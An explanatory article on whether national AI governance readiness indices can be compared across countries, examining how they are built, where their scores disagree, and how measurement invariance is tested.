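# Can AI governance readiness indices be compared across countries?

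## What AI governance readiness indices measure and how they are built

An AI governance readiness index is a composite score that compares countries on how well placed they are to govern artificial intelligence, to use it in government, or both. Consultancies, international organisations, research centres and advocacy groups publish such scores, some under the names "preparedness" or "maturity", using broadly similar methods. A publisher collects several dozen indicators for each country. Each indicator is one measured item, such as "has a published national AI strategy" or the number of internet users per 100 inhabitants. The publisher puts the indicators on a common scale, averages them and ranks the countries by the result. The average is a proxy for a construct, which is something the publisher wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Governments quote the ranks, and some adopt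 them as targets. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) notes that Saudi Arabia's national data and AI strategy includes the goal of a place among the top 15 countries in AI.

### What people claim from a ranking

Many of the quoted ranks come from the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights and now in its eighth edition. Middle East AI News reported that Egypt ranked first in Africa in the 2025 edition and had climbed 14 places in a year, from 65th of 188 countries to 51st of 195 (*Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*).

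That report contains two claims that need separate support. "Egypt is ahead of South Africa" compares two countries within one edition. It holds if the indicators mean the same thing in both countries and the gap is larger than the error in the scores. "Egypt has improved" compares a country with itself over time, so it needs the same instrument on both occasions. Readers also use such tables to say that a region lags, as when Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) placed Sub-Saharan Africa eighth of nine regions on both governance and policy capacity in the Oxford Insights report. Such a claim fails if the indicators overlook the same sort of activity across the whole region. Economists also compare the scores with outcomes. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), for example, plotted a preparedness index against the share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. Anyone who wants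 to explain an outcome this way has to know what the score includes, because an index that contains schooling and internet access will follow national income whatever happens with AI.

Egypt's claim to have improved is the weaker of its two claims, because the index changed between editions. Iida and colleagues changed the research question. Up to 2024 Oxford Insights asked how ready a government was to implement AI in public services, while the 2025 edition asks "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" UCLA's *Data Critique* of the 2024 edition counts 40 indicators in three pillars, and the 2025 edition has 69 in six. Egypt's rise from 55.6 points to 57.5 therefore compares scores built in different ways. The same problem affects the 14-place rise that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) and the 16-place rise that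 The Diplomatic Insight reported in *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*. These countries may well have improved, but the changes in rank cannot show it.

Egypt's lead in Africa is more secure, at least in the total score. When Oxford Insights reissued the ranking with corrected scores in January 2026, Egypt slipped to 52nd but stayed well ahead of South Africa, the next African country, at 65th. On the Governance pillar, however, Egypt's 67.50 is only the seventh-best score in Africa, behind Morocco, Rwanda, Nigeria, South Africa, Mauritius and Kenya. Egypt owes its overall place largely to a perfect 100 for Policy Capacity and the continent's best score for Development and Diffusion, which covers the AI sector and its workforce. The index therefore ranks Egypt first in Africa for overall AI readiness, but not for governing AI.

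Arab News, in *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025), took Saudi Arabia's first place in the Middle East and North Africa as a sign of rapid progress in adopting AI across government services. A first place reflects a country's level and doesn't measure how fast it is progressing. On Public Sector Adoption, the pillar closest to the headline, the United Arab Emirates scores higher than Saudi Arabia in the corrected table, 97.27 to 88.62.

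### The main indices

Iida and colleagues group their 69 indicators into 14 dimensions, and the dimensions into six pillars. Policy Capacity and Governance deal with a government's plans and rules for AI. AI Infrastructure covers the technical base, Development and Diffusion the AI sector and its workforce, and Public Sector Adoption the government's own use of AI. The sixth pillar, Resilience, covers how a government handles the social, economic and security strains that AI brings. Iida and colleagues justify the broader question by arguing that public services are only one way AI reaches the public, and that governments also have to limit harm. They call the framework normative, meaning that it lists what governments ought to be thinking about, but they try to stay neutral on method, so a country with soft-law programmes can earn credit as well as one with a statute.

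The International Monetary Fund (IMF) built its *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* for economists. According to its documentation note, the index measures how prepared countries are to adopt AI across the economy, as distinct from whether they lead in inventing it. The score averages four parts, which cover digital infrastructure, people's skills and the labour market, innovation and openness to trade, and what the IMF calls "regulation and ethics", meaning the legal framework and the quality of government. The index has 2023 figures for 174 countries, which BIS was still using in 2026.

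The Global Index on Responsible AI, published by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, instead starts from human rights and tracks whether governments protect people as AI spreads. For the second edition, released in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, more than 150 researchers collected and checked over 100,000 data points, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The main finding, as reported by African Wireless Comms (2026), is that strategies and laws are multiplying faster than the bodies that could enforce them.

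AGILE, the AI Governance International Evaluation Index, comes from a research team in Beijing. Levy Yeyati describes its four pillars as AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and the effectiveness of governance. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, published the OECD.AI Index in February 2026. OECD (2026) presents it as a way to track how far governments have carried out the organisation's AI recommendation. Its five components match the recommendation's five pieces of advice to governments: invest in research, foster an inclusive ecosystem, shape an enabling policy environment, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, moves furthest from ranking countries individually. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* groups them into tiers according to how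 well their policies match democratic values.

| Index | Publisher | What it is for | Countries | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Oxford Insights: Iida and colleagues | Can the government harness AI to benefit the public? | 195 | 69 indicators, six pillars | Policy instruments, economic and technical measures |
| AI Preparedness Index 2023 | IMF | Is the economy prepared to adopt AI? | 174 | 29 listed items, four parts | Official statistics, survey data, perception surveys |
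| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance | Does the state protect rights as AI spreads? | 135 | Over 100,000 data points | Evidence that researchers collect in each country |
| AGILE 2025 | Beijing research team, described by Levy Yeyati | How capable is the country of governing AI? | 40 | 43 indicators, four pillars | Policy documents and other mixed sources |
| OECD.AI Index, February 2026 | OECD | Has the country carried out the OECD AI recommendation? | OECD members | 28 indicators, five components | AI-specific data where they exist |
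| AI and Democratic Values Index 2025 | CAIDP | Do AI policies fit democratic values? | 30 in the first edition, more since | Tiers | Assessment of policies and commitments |

Two of these publishers warn against using their indices to rank countries, though press releases tend to omit the warnings. The IMF tells users to treat its score as an indicative guide to areas for improvement, because so much of it records opinion. The OECD describes its index as "not intended as a country ranking" and adds that it does not measure overall AI readiness. It also advises caution in comparing years, since the indicators may change.

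### Adopting AI and governing it

Most of the confusion in using these indices arises because "readiness" can mean either readiness to adopt AI or capacity to govern it. An index may measure one or average the two. A country with good networks, skilled workers and a lively industry may be well placed to use AI but have few rules or no body to enforce them, and the reverse also happens.

The titles of these indexes are a poor guide to what they measure. Levy Yeyati proposes using "readiness" for the capacity to adopt AI now and "preparedness" for the capacity to adapt to its later effects through retraining, social protection, agile regulation and public trust. By these definitions the IMF's index measures adaptation, but the IMF describes it in its own note as a measure of preparedness for adoption. The index covers both, since it includes social protection coverage as well as broadband.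 Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classifies nine indexes by whether they describe the supply of AI, the demand for it, or both. This separates a Stanford ranking of AI industry and research from the rest, but groups the Oxford Insights, IMF, responsible AI and democratic values indexes together on the demand side. Indexes with "governance" in their names can also cover other subjects. In July 2026 China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) covered a new global AI governance index from a Chinese centre, whose report also gave weight to balanced AI growth and the sharing of AI's benefits.

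Nigeria is the clearest example of how a country's rank depends on what an index measures. *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Nigeria came 38th of 135 countries, and first in Africa, on the Global Index on Responsible AI. Oxford Insights ranks it 70th of 195, fourth in Sub-Saharan Africa and also behind Egypt. Oxford's component scores are consistent with both results. Nigeria scores 80.50 for Policy Capacity and 78.13 for Governance, but 39.10 for AI Infrastructure and 39.45 for Development and Diffusion. An index of rights and rules reflects Nigeria's strength in the first two areas, while a general readiness score also averages in the two weaker ones.

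The same is true at the top of the table. The United States ranks first overall, and its scores for infrastructure (91.77) and diffusion (88.16) are far above any other country's. But more than two dozen countries, including Uruguay and Viet Nam, score higher than its 82.50 on Governance. The Governance pillar is therefore at least a better basis than the total for comparing countries on governance. The next section covers how closely different publishers' totals agree, but as an indication, Levy Yeyati found an average correlation of about a third across seven indices.

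### From indicators to a rank

Publishers make a series of choices when they turn raw data into a rank, and each choice has defensible alternatives. OECD (2026) lists the steps for its own index as harmonising the data, imputing missing values, normalising, weighting and aggregating. Publishers select the indicators before any of these steps.

When publishers choose indicators, they mainly trade relevance to AI against country coverage. The IMF wanted to include nearly every economy, so it used data that exist nearly everywhere, such as fixed telephone lines, postal reliability, the mean tariff rate and public spending on education. It gives reasons for each (reliable post goes with logistics and e-commerce, which generate data for AI), but of the 29 items it lists, only the one on research output and patents in frontier technology mentions AI. The OECD used AI-specific data wherever it could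 and ended up with 28 indicators for its own members. These items are formative indicators, meaning that they partly define what the publisher means by preparedness, whereas reflective indicators are effects of the thing being measured. Removing tariffs from the IMF's list would therefore slightly change what "preparedness" means.

Scores also depend on what information index compilers can find. Levy Yeyati argues that indices favor what is easy to count, and that digital government work in Uruguay and Brazil is under-recorded partly because the documents are in Spanish or Portuguese. Iida and colleagues rank China 8th but believe this is too low, since outsiders have limited access to information about government initiatives and deployment. They invite governments to submit evidence for the 2026 edition, which should fill gaps, especially for governments that can spare the staff to do so.

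**Missing data.** When a country lacks a figure, the publisher can drop the country, average the figures that remain, or estimate the missing one from earlier years or similar countries. Under a rule it tightened in December 2024, the IMF doesn't publish a country's score for a part of its index, or its total score, if fewer than 25 percent of that part's variables are available. A country with three of the eleven human capital items can therefore still get a human capital score. Even this lenient rule removed Uzbekistan, Taiwan, Afghanistan, Somalia and several small economies. Oxford Insights ranks all four named here, with Taiwan 31st and Uzbekistan 62nd, so the two indices' averages for the same region may cover different countries.

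**Rescaling.** Telephone lines per 100 people and a survey rating from 1 to 7 cannot go into one average as they stand. The IMF uses min-max rescaling:

x′ = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x is the country's value, and x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest values in the whole sample. The worst country gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall between in proportion. The common alternative is the z-score:

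z = (x − m) / s

where m is the average across countries and s the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average country. Min-max scores depend heavily on the two extreme countries, so one outlier can squeeze everyone else into a narrow band. Z-scores use the whole distribution and cope a little better, though badly skewed data trouble both. NIPFP, an Indian public finance institute, dealt with skewed patent and investment figures in its own index by taking logarithms first, then standardising, averaging with equal weights and finally rescaling to run from 0 to 1.

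With either formula, a score describes a country's position relative to the others in the sample. Even if nothing changes in that country, its score can rise or fall when the best or worst performer changes or when new countries join.

**Weighting.** Equal weights are the usual default. Oxford Insights used them at every level in 2024, and the IMF takes simple averages within each of its four parts and then across the parts. Individual items can still have different weights in the total, because some parts contain more items than others. If every listed item counts the same within its part, each of the ten digital infrastructure items carries 1/40 of the IMF total, while each of the two regulation items carries 1/8, five times as much. A panel of experts sets the weights for Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a ranking of 36 countries whose method is described in *The Global AI Vibrancy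 Tool* (2024).

The 2025 Oxford index does not weight its six pillars equally. Denmark's pillar scores average 80.0 and Germany's 78.6, yet Germany ranks 6th and Denmark 11th. Countries that rank higher than their simple averages would imply, such as Germany, China and Malaysia, tend to be strong on infrastructure and the AI industry, which suggests that those pillars carry more weight in the total.

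A publisher can also derive the weights from the data through principal component analysis, which gives more weight to items that move together. The IMF tried this and called the results equivalent to those from simple averages. NIPFP found correlations above 0.99 between the two methods. These checks suggest that the weighting method made little difference, but they reuse the same items, so they cannot show that the items were the right ones.

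**Averaging.** Most publishers use the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. Bolivia scores exactly 0.00 for Policy Capacity in the 2025 Oxford index and still ranks 139th, sixteen places above Barbados, which has no zero anywhere. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean gives countries with uneven component scores a lower overall score than countries with the same average but even scores, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. Publishers who use it therefore usually rescale the components to a range that starts slightly above zero.

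Three invented countries show how the choices made in building an index interact. Country A has a published AI strategy (1 point), B has a draft (0.5) and C has none (0). Internet use is lowest in A and highest in C, as are executives' ratings of the legal system in a survey that uses a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Strategy | Internet users per 100 | Executives' rating | Min-max scores | Equal weights | Strategy counts half | Geometric mean |
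|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 80 | 4 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| C | 0 | 90 | 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

With equal weights, C leads. If the strategy counts for half and the other two items for a quarter each, B leads and A and C tie. B also leads under the geometric mean, where A and C score zero. Z-scores with equal weights are −0.46 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.33 for C, the same order as the min-max scores.

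Now suppose nobody ran the executive survey in A, and the publisher averages the remaining indicators. A's score rises to 0.50 because its poor survey rating is no longer counted. B's score falls to 0.42 because B now has the lowest survey rating in the sample, which is scored as 0. A now ranks above B, although nothing has changed in either country. Real indices have more indicators and many more countries, which makes such swings smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

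### Where opinion enters the scores

Some indicators are counts or documents, while others are perception-based and record what experts, executives or citizens think. The difference matters for comparison because people in two countries can rate the same situation differently.

The IMF's index is the easiest to break down because the IMF labels each item. It labels ten of the 29 items as surveys of perceptions, and an eleventh, on the free movement of capital and people, is based on expert judgement.

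| Part of the IMF index | Items | Perception surveys | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | 2 | Postal reliability; online public services |
| Human capital and labour market | 11 | 5 | Graduates' skills; wage flexibility; pay and productivity; labour mobility; labour market policies |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | 1, plus one expert judgement | Non-tariff barriers; movement of capital and people |
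| Regulation and ethics | 2 | 2 | Legal adaptability to digital business; government effectiveness with voice and accountability |

A third of the items come from perception surveys. If items count equally within each part, these ten items make up about 45 percent of the total score, because they are concentrated in the part with the fewest items. Six of the ten come from the World Economic Forum (WEF) Executive Opinion Survey, which surveys business executives, and those six account for nearly a quarter of the total score.

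The regulation and ethics part is based entirely on opinions, and none of it is specific to AI. One item records how well executives think the legal framework adapts to digital business models. The other combines government effectiveness with voice and accountability, from World Bank and UN data. Guite (2024), in *Responsible AI Readiness Index*, a talk at an IMF statistics forum, objected that this part ignores existing laws. If a parliament passed a full AI statute, its country's score here would not change until the people who answer general questions about the legal system changed their answers. A researcher therefore could not use this score to test, for example, whether AI regulation is associated with investment. It may still be a reasonable guide to whether a state can enforce whatever rules it adopts.

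Other publishers use judgement at different stages. The Global Index on Responsible AI is based on evidence about each country, but someone has to decide whether a given policy counts and how much. The OECD also scores the AI maturity of central governments in its Digital Government Index, using governments' own survey answers. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no data for Germany or the United States, which did not take part.

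Oxford Insights' earlier editions included regulatory quality, accountability and government effectiveness from the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), the World Bank's six composites of expert and survey opinion. The 2025 scores suggest that the index no longer uses WGI data, at least in the two pillars closest to governance, Policy Capacity and Governance. Eleven countries, from Angola to Venezuela, score exactly 15.50 for Policy Capacity, and the United States, China, Canada, Chile and Denmark all score 92.50. On the Governance pillar, Bahrain, Mauritius, Peru, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates all score 72.50. Checklists of documents and institutions produce ties like these. WGI scores differ between countries in the decimals, so they would have broken the ties unless Oxford Insights had first sorted the countries into bands. Scores for AI Infrastructure, Development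 and Diffusion, and Resilience are spread out with few ties, so those pillars could still include perception data. Readers can check the full dataset, which Oxford Insights publishes for download, before treating any of those three pillars as a record of facts.

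## How far the indices agree with one another

A ranking is easier to believe if a second publisher, working separately, ranks the countries similarly. Two studies have looked for this kind of agreement. Levy Yeyati compared seven indices and found average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent. In July 2026 Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, compared five sources and concluded that all of them track one underlying quantity, with a consistency score of 0.93 out of 1. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in which indices the studies used, which countries those indices cover and what the two figures measure.

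### Seven indices side by side

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.47 corresponds to about 22 percent.

Levy Yeyati started with five indices: Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford's vibrancy tool, the Global AI Index from the British outlet Tortoise Media, and the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, which covers digital transformation in general. Their average correlation was 0.47. Adding AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered it to 0.33. Levy Yeyati gives the same range in a later version of the paper, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026.

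The averages hide very different pairs. Oxford Insights and the IMF correlate at 0.93, and Tortoise and Stanford at 0.88. The IMF and Stanford manage only 0.32, Tortoise and Going Digital 0.05, and the Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford −0.44. The same country can therefore hold very different ranks:

| Index (countries, by Levy Yeyati's count) | Estonia | China | India | United States |
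|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise (83) | 32 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Stanford (36) | 32 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Oxford Insights (183) | 21 | 23 | 45 | 1 |
| OECD Going Digital (44) | 2 | 11 | 25 | 5 |
| IMF (191) | 5 | 29 | 65 | 3 |
| AGILE (40) | not covered | 1 | 34 | 2 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (138) | 6 | 32 | 25 | 5 |
| Gap between best and worst rank | 30 | 31 | 61 | 4 |

The gaps in rank are a rough measure, because 32nd is near the bottom of a list of 36 countries but near the top of a list of 138. Still, country size explains much of the pattern. Stanford mostly counts totals, such as papers, patents and private investment, which favour China and India. The IMF mostly uses rates, such as broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, which let a country as small as Estonia score well. Estonia is ahead of China on four of the six indices that rank both, and China is ahead on the two that reward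 volume. A claim that either country is ahead therefore needs to specify whether it refers to totals or to results relative to size. The United States is in the top five on all seven indices, so it is among the leaders whichever one is used.

Indices meant to measure the same thing can disagree. Levy Yeyati compared the innovation and research parts of six indices and found an average correlation of 0.58, but only 0.02 between Stanford's and the IMF's. On governance, Oxford's governance and ethics score correlates at 0.85 with the IMF's regulation and ethics score and at 0.79 with the governance score of the Global Index on Responsible AI. But AGILE's "governance environment" pillar correlates at 0.02 with Oxford's score and at −0.15 with the IMF's. It also correlates negatively with AGILE's other two governance pillars (−0.34 and −0.23), so a country's standing on AGILE depends heavily on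 which pillar one uses.

Some of Levy Yeyati's figures need caution. In a comparison of Latin America with the rest of the world, the notes list 58 countries in the region and 306 outside it for the Oxford index. The total of 364 is far more countries than exist and about twice the 183 that Levy Yeyati says the index covers. The counts for Going Digital, AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI are also about double their true coverage, possibly because the spreadsheet lists most countries twice. Duplicating every row would not affect a correlation, but duplicating only some rows or misaligning them can change it. The Oxford scores also seem to come from a different edition than the one named. Levy Yeyati lists the United States at 87.03 in 2023, while Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues give 84.8 for that year.

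The weakest correlations are the most doubtful. Levy Yeyati reports that the Global Index on Responsible AI barely correlates with the others, yet its parts correlate at around 0.8 with the matching parts of the Oxford and IMF indices. Its reported correlation of −0.44 with the Stanford index is also surprising, because the United States has by far the highest Stanford score and comes fifth on responsible AI. For the five countries whose scores Levy Yeyati prints (the four above and the United Kingdom), the correlation is +0.21. Five countries are too few to prove much, but the average of 0.33 is probably too low.

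### What an alpha of 0.93 means

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues took the 2023 Oxford index as their main measure and set four other sources beside it:

- the IMF's index
- a composite of their own from Stanford's AI Index report, covering private investment, publications, talent and policy initiatives
- the UN's E-Government Development Index (EGDI), which scores how well governments can deliver services online
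- the World Bank's figure for fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people

About 149 countries had data for all five. The Oxford index correlates with the other four at between 0.74 and 0.89.

The 0.93 is Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test hang together. In its standardised form it is

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of indices and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha rises with k even if r stays the same. Levy Yeyati's five indices, with r = 0.47, give 2.35 / 2.88, or about 0.82. The seven indices with r = 0.33 give 0.78, and twenty indices that agreed no better would reach 0.91. Researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7. If Levy Yeyati had reported alpha, the same data would have looked like good evidence of agreement.

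An alpha of 0.93 from five sources implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between them. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues report two more statistics that imply similar averages. The first principal component, the weighted combination of the sources that captures the most variation, accounts for 76 percent of the total, which implies an average correlation of about 0.70. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings, is 0.81, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.76. All three statistics measure the same agreement, and the fair comparison between the two studies is 0.47 against roughly 0.73.

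A high alpha also doesn't establish that the indices measure only one dimension. Suppose six invented indices fall into two groups of three, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group and zero between the groups. The average correlation is 0.32 and alpha is 0.74, even though the two groups measure unrelated things. Levy Yeyati's data tend toward this pattern, with Oxford and the IMF in one cluster and Tortoise and Stanford in another. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues included one source on the volume of AI activity and four that draw heavily on digital infrastructure and public administration, so a single dimension was likely to dominate.

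### Narrow samples

A correlation also depends on how much the countries in the sample differ. Across the whole world, large differences in connectivity and administration swamp the errors in the scores. Stanford, AGILE and Going Digital cover at most 44 countries each, most of them rich or large, and in such a group the errors matter more. Statisticians call this range restriction. If selection narrows the spread of one of the two measures, the correlation becomes

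r′ = r u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among all countries and u is the spread in the selected group divided by the spread among all countries. With r = 0.90 and a spread a quarter as wide, r′ is 0.46.

A quarter is a little extreme for these indices. Spivakovskyy, Kesoyan and colleagues (2026), in *E-government development*, give the standard deviation of the EGDI as 0.08 in the 36 countries that Stanford covers and 0.21 in a sample of 170, a ratio of 0.38. At that ratio, a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.62. The lowest correlation that Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues report for the Oxford index, 0.74, falls to 0.39, not far from the 0.32 that Levy Yeyati found between the IMF and Stanford indices. Narrow coverage can therefore explain a good part of the gap between the studies. It cannot explain the correlation of −0.44, because this kind of selection moves a correlation towards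 zero but never reverses its sign.

Levy Yeyati mentions coverage, different data years and different scales as possible causes. The scales can be ruled out, because multiplying every score in an index by 100 doesn't change its correlation with another index.

The Oxford and IMF indices are the one pair that both studies compared on a wide sample. The correlations were similar, at 0.93 in Levy Yeyati and 0.86 in Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues.

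### Inputs that the indices share

Some of this agreement comes from indices that reuse each other's data. The *E-Government Survey 2024*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2024), defines the EGDI as the average of three indices, for online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital. Oxford Insights used the online services and telecommunications indices directly in its 2023 edition. Portulans Institute's list of the IMF's indicators and their sources has seven items from the UN on phone and internet connections, online services and schooling, the same three subjects the EGDI covers. One of the seven is fixed broadband, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues then counted again as a separate source.

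The two UN items make up about 5 percent of the 2023 Oxford score. The seven UN items make up about 17 percent of the IMF score, if items count equally within each part. The WGI make up another 6 percent of the Oxford score, and some of the same data feed an item worth an eighth of the IMF score. These overlaps are too small to produce a correlation of 0.89 by themselves. More of the agreement must come from indicators that differ in name but are correlated, such as households with internet access, mobile subscriptions and digital skills, which all tend to rise with national income.

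Missing data also make the indices agree more closely. Oxford Insights filled most gaps in the 2023 edition of its index with the average for countries in the same region and income group. The score of a country with little data is therefore partly an average for its region and income level, and it will agree with any other measure that follows region and income.

Similar rankings for a country on the Oxford, IMF and UN lists therefore amount to less than three independent confirmations. Agreement between indices that collect different evidence is stronger support. The Global Index on Responsible AI collects its own evidence, so the 0.78 correlation between its governance score and the IMF's regulation score would support both quite strongly, if Levy Yeyati's spreadsheet is correct on this point.

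### Agreement and shared error

Even independent indices can be wrong in the same direction. Comparing countries with an index requires measurement invariance, meaning that the index relates to what it measures in the same way in every group of countries. Correlations between indices do not test for this.

Two indices can agree because their researchers make the same mistake. Suppose two countries are equally able to govern AI and both deserve 60 points, but one publishes its policies in a language that few index researchers read. If the research teams for two indices both miss a quarter of that country's work, both will give it 45 and wrongly rank it below the other.

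Two indices can agree closely across a whole table of countries partly because they share a bias. Suppose each score is the sum of a country's true capacity, a bias common to both indices and an error specific to each index, all uncorrelated with one another. If true capacity and the common bias each have a standard deviation of 10, and each index's error has one of 5, the two indices correlate at 200/225, or 0.89, which is also the correlation that Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found between Oxford and the EGDI. Yet each index correlates with true capacity at only 0.67. The common bias raises the correlation between the indices but lowers each one's correlation with true capacity.

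Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The Stanford and IMF indices could both be accurate and still correlate weakly, because Stanford's measures the volume of AI activity and the IMF's measures the conditions for adopting AI.

### Whether the scores predict outcomes

Another way to check an index is to test whether countries with better scores also do better on something else that matters. Three teams have tried this with panel data, which follow the same countries over several years. With such data, researchers can test whether governments with high scores perform better than those with low scores, and also whether a government performs better after its own score rises. A fixed-effects model isolates the second comparison by measuring each country against its own average.

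| Study | Score and outcome | Sample | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues | Oxford index and EGDI | About 177 countries, 2019–2023 | Strong link | No clear effect |
| Spivakovskyy and colleagues | Oxford index and EGDI | 170 countries; 2020, 2022, 2024 | Positive link | Positive, 0.17 |
| Spivakovskyy and colleagues | Stanford vibrancy score and EGDI | 36 countries; 2018, 2020, 2022 | Positive link | No clear effect |
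| Zakharkina | Oxford index and Chandler Good Government Index | 97 countries, 2021–2024 | Positive link | No clear effect |

The Oxford index and the EGDI are linked partly by construction, because the EGDI's components are among the Oxford indicators. If a country's UN online services score rose by 0.30 and nothing else changed, its EGDI would rise by 0.10 and its 2023 Oxford score by about 0.8 points. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues go further and use the EGDI both as one of their five readiness sources and as their main outcome. They acknowledge that some of the associations are "partly mechanical". In their main regression, they report a standardised coefficient of 0.82 and say that readiness accounts for 82 percent of the variation in the EGDI, but with a single predictor that share should be the square of the coefficient, which is 67 percent.

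When Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues looked at changes within countries, they found effects too small to distinguish from zero. A country's first national AI strategy made no clear difference either. These results are weaker evidence against the index than they seem. The UN publishes the EGDI every two years, and the researchers carried each value forward to fill the year between, so the EGDI scores in their data could not change in those years.

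The one positive result within countries is the estimate of 0.17 that Spivakovskyy and colleagues found for the Oxford index, using scores transformed to make their distribution more regular. Apart from the shared inputs, there are two reasons to doubt it. First, their tables for this panel contain no estimate with year effects, which would remove changes common to all countries. In their smaller Stanford panel, the average EGDI score rose sharply after 2018, which they attribute to the pandemic. Adding year effects to that panel moved the estimate for AI vibrancy from 0.24 to −0.41, though neither is distinguishable from zero. Second, UN DESA added a measure of e-government literacy to the EGDI in 2024, so the definition of the outcome changed in the panel's last year.

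The other reason concerns their conclusion that lasting differences between countries matter little. They tested this by adding each country's average readiness score to the model. That average does not change over time, so a fixed-effects model has to drop it. Their table still gives an estimate for it, −0.003, which suggests that the variable contained something other than the country averages.

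*Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?* (Zakharkina, 2025) compares Oxford's readiness index with the Chandler Good Government Index, which scores governments from 0 to 1 and has less obvious overlap with it. The Chandler index is also a composite, and the paper does not examine whether the two share inputs. In a model that combines differences between countries with changes within them over time, a country with 10 more readiness points scores about 0.039 higher on good government. Within countries, with year effects included, a 10-point rise in readiness is associated with a 0.0085 fall in the good government score, which is indistinguishable from zero under the more cautious tests. Lasting differences between countries account for about 90 percent of the variation that readiness leaves unexplained in the first model.

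Four years is a short time for better AI policy to improve a government. Oxford Insights also replaced four of its indicators in the 2023 edition alone, and year effects remove only the average shift that such changes cause. Zakharkina's panel does not support treating a rising score as a sign of better government, though it does not prove that readiness has no effect.

The comparison between countries is more favourable to the indices, but it provides little evidence about AI in particular. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues repeated their cross-country tests with broadband subscriptions as the only predictor. The best-connected tenth of countries scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on the outcomes than the rest, compared with gaps of 0.62 to 0.66 for the indices that give weight to governance. The broadband gap was therefore about 70 percent as large, although broadband subscriptions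 contain no information about AI policy.

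## How measurement invariance is tested

Agreement between indices cannot show that a score means the same thing in every country. Survey researchers can test this more directly when they have several questions about one construct and many respondents in each country. For example, if a thousand people per country rate how much they trust parliament, the courts and the police, researchers can check whether the answers are correlated in the same way in Poland as in Peru.

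A question is invariant if two people with the same level of the construct are equally likely to give each answer, whatever country they live in. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of research on individual questions, distinguishes whether a question is invariant from whether countries' averages differ. People in one country can trust their institutions far more than people in another, even when every question works the same way in both. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) write in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance makes scores comparable but not equal, and that few comparative studies in sociology and political science test for it before comparing countries.

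### The factor model

Researchers usually model one person's answer to one question as

x = ν + λη + ε

Here x is the answer and η (eta) is the person's level of the construct. The intercept ν (nu) is the expected answer when the construct is at zero. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected answer rises when the construct rises by one unit. The error term ε is everything else that affected the answer. Leitgöb and colleagues illustrate the model with three questions on immigration: whether immigrants should be welcome, get support on arrival and receive encouragement to come. A person's general attitude influences all three answers, so they rise and fall together. Formative indicators, which help to define a construct, do not fit this model and need other checks. A published AI strategy is one example.

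Over many respondents the errors average out to about zero, which leaves

average x = ν + λ × average η

A country's average answer depends on the intercept and the loading as well as on the construct. Suppose two countries answer a question about trust in the courts on a scale from 1 to 5. In country A the intercept is 3.0 and average trust is 0, so the average answer is 3.0 whatever the loading. In country B the intercept is 2.5, the loading is 0.8 and average trust is 0.5, so the average answer is 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.9. People in B trust their courts more, but A ranks higher by average answer because B's lower intercept reduces its average by 0.5 and its higher trust adds only 0.4.

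Intercepts can differ simply because a translator chose a stronger word for the top answer, or because people in country B avoid the top of any scale.

With one question, nobody could detect the problem, because B's average of 2.9 could come from either a low intercept or low trust. Suppose the survey had two more questions, each with an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8 in both countries. A would average 3.0 on all three questions, while B would average 2.9, 3.4 and 3.4. If B had the same intercepts as A, no single level of trust could produce all three of B's averages, so the first question stands out.

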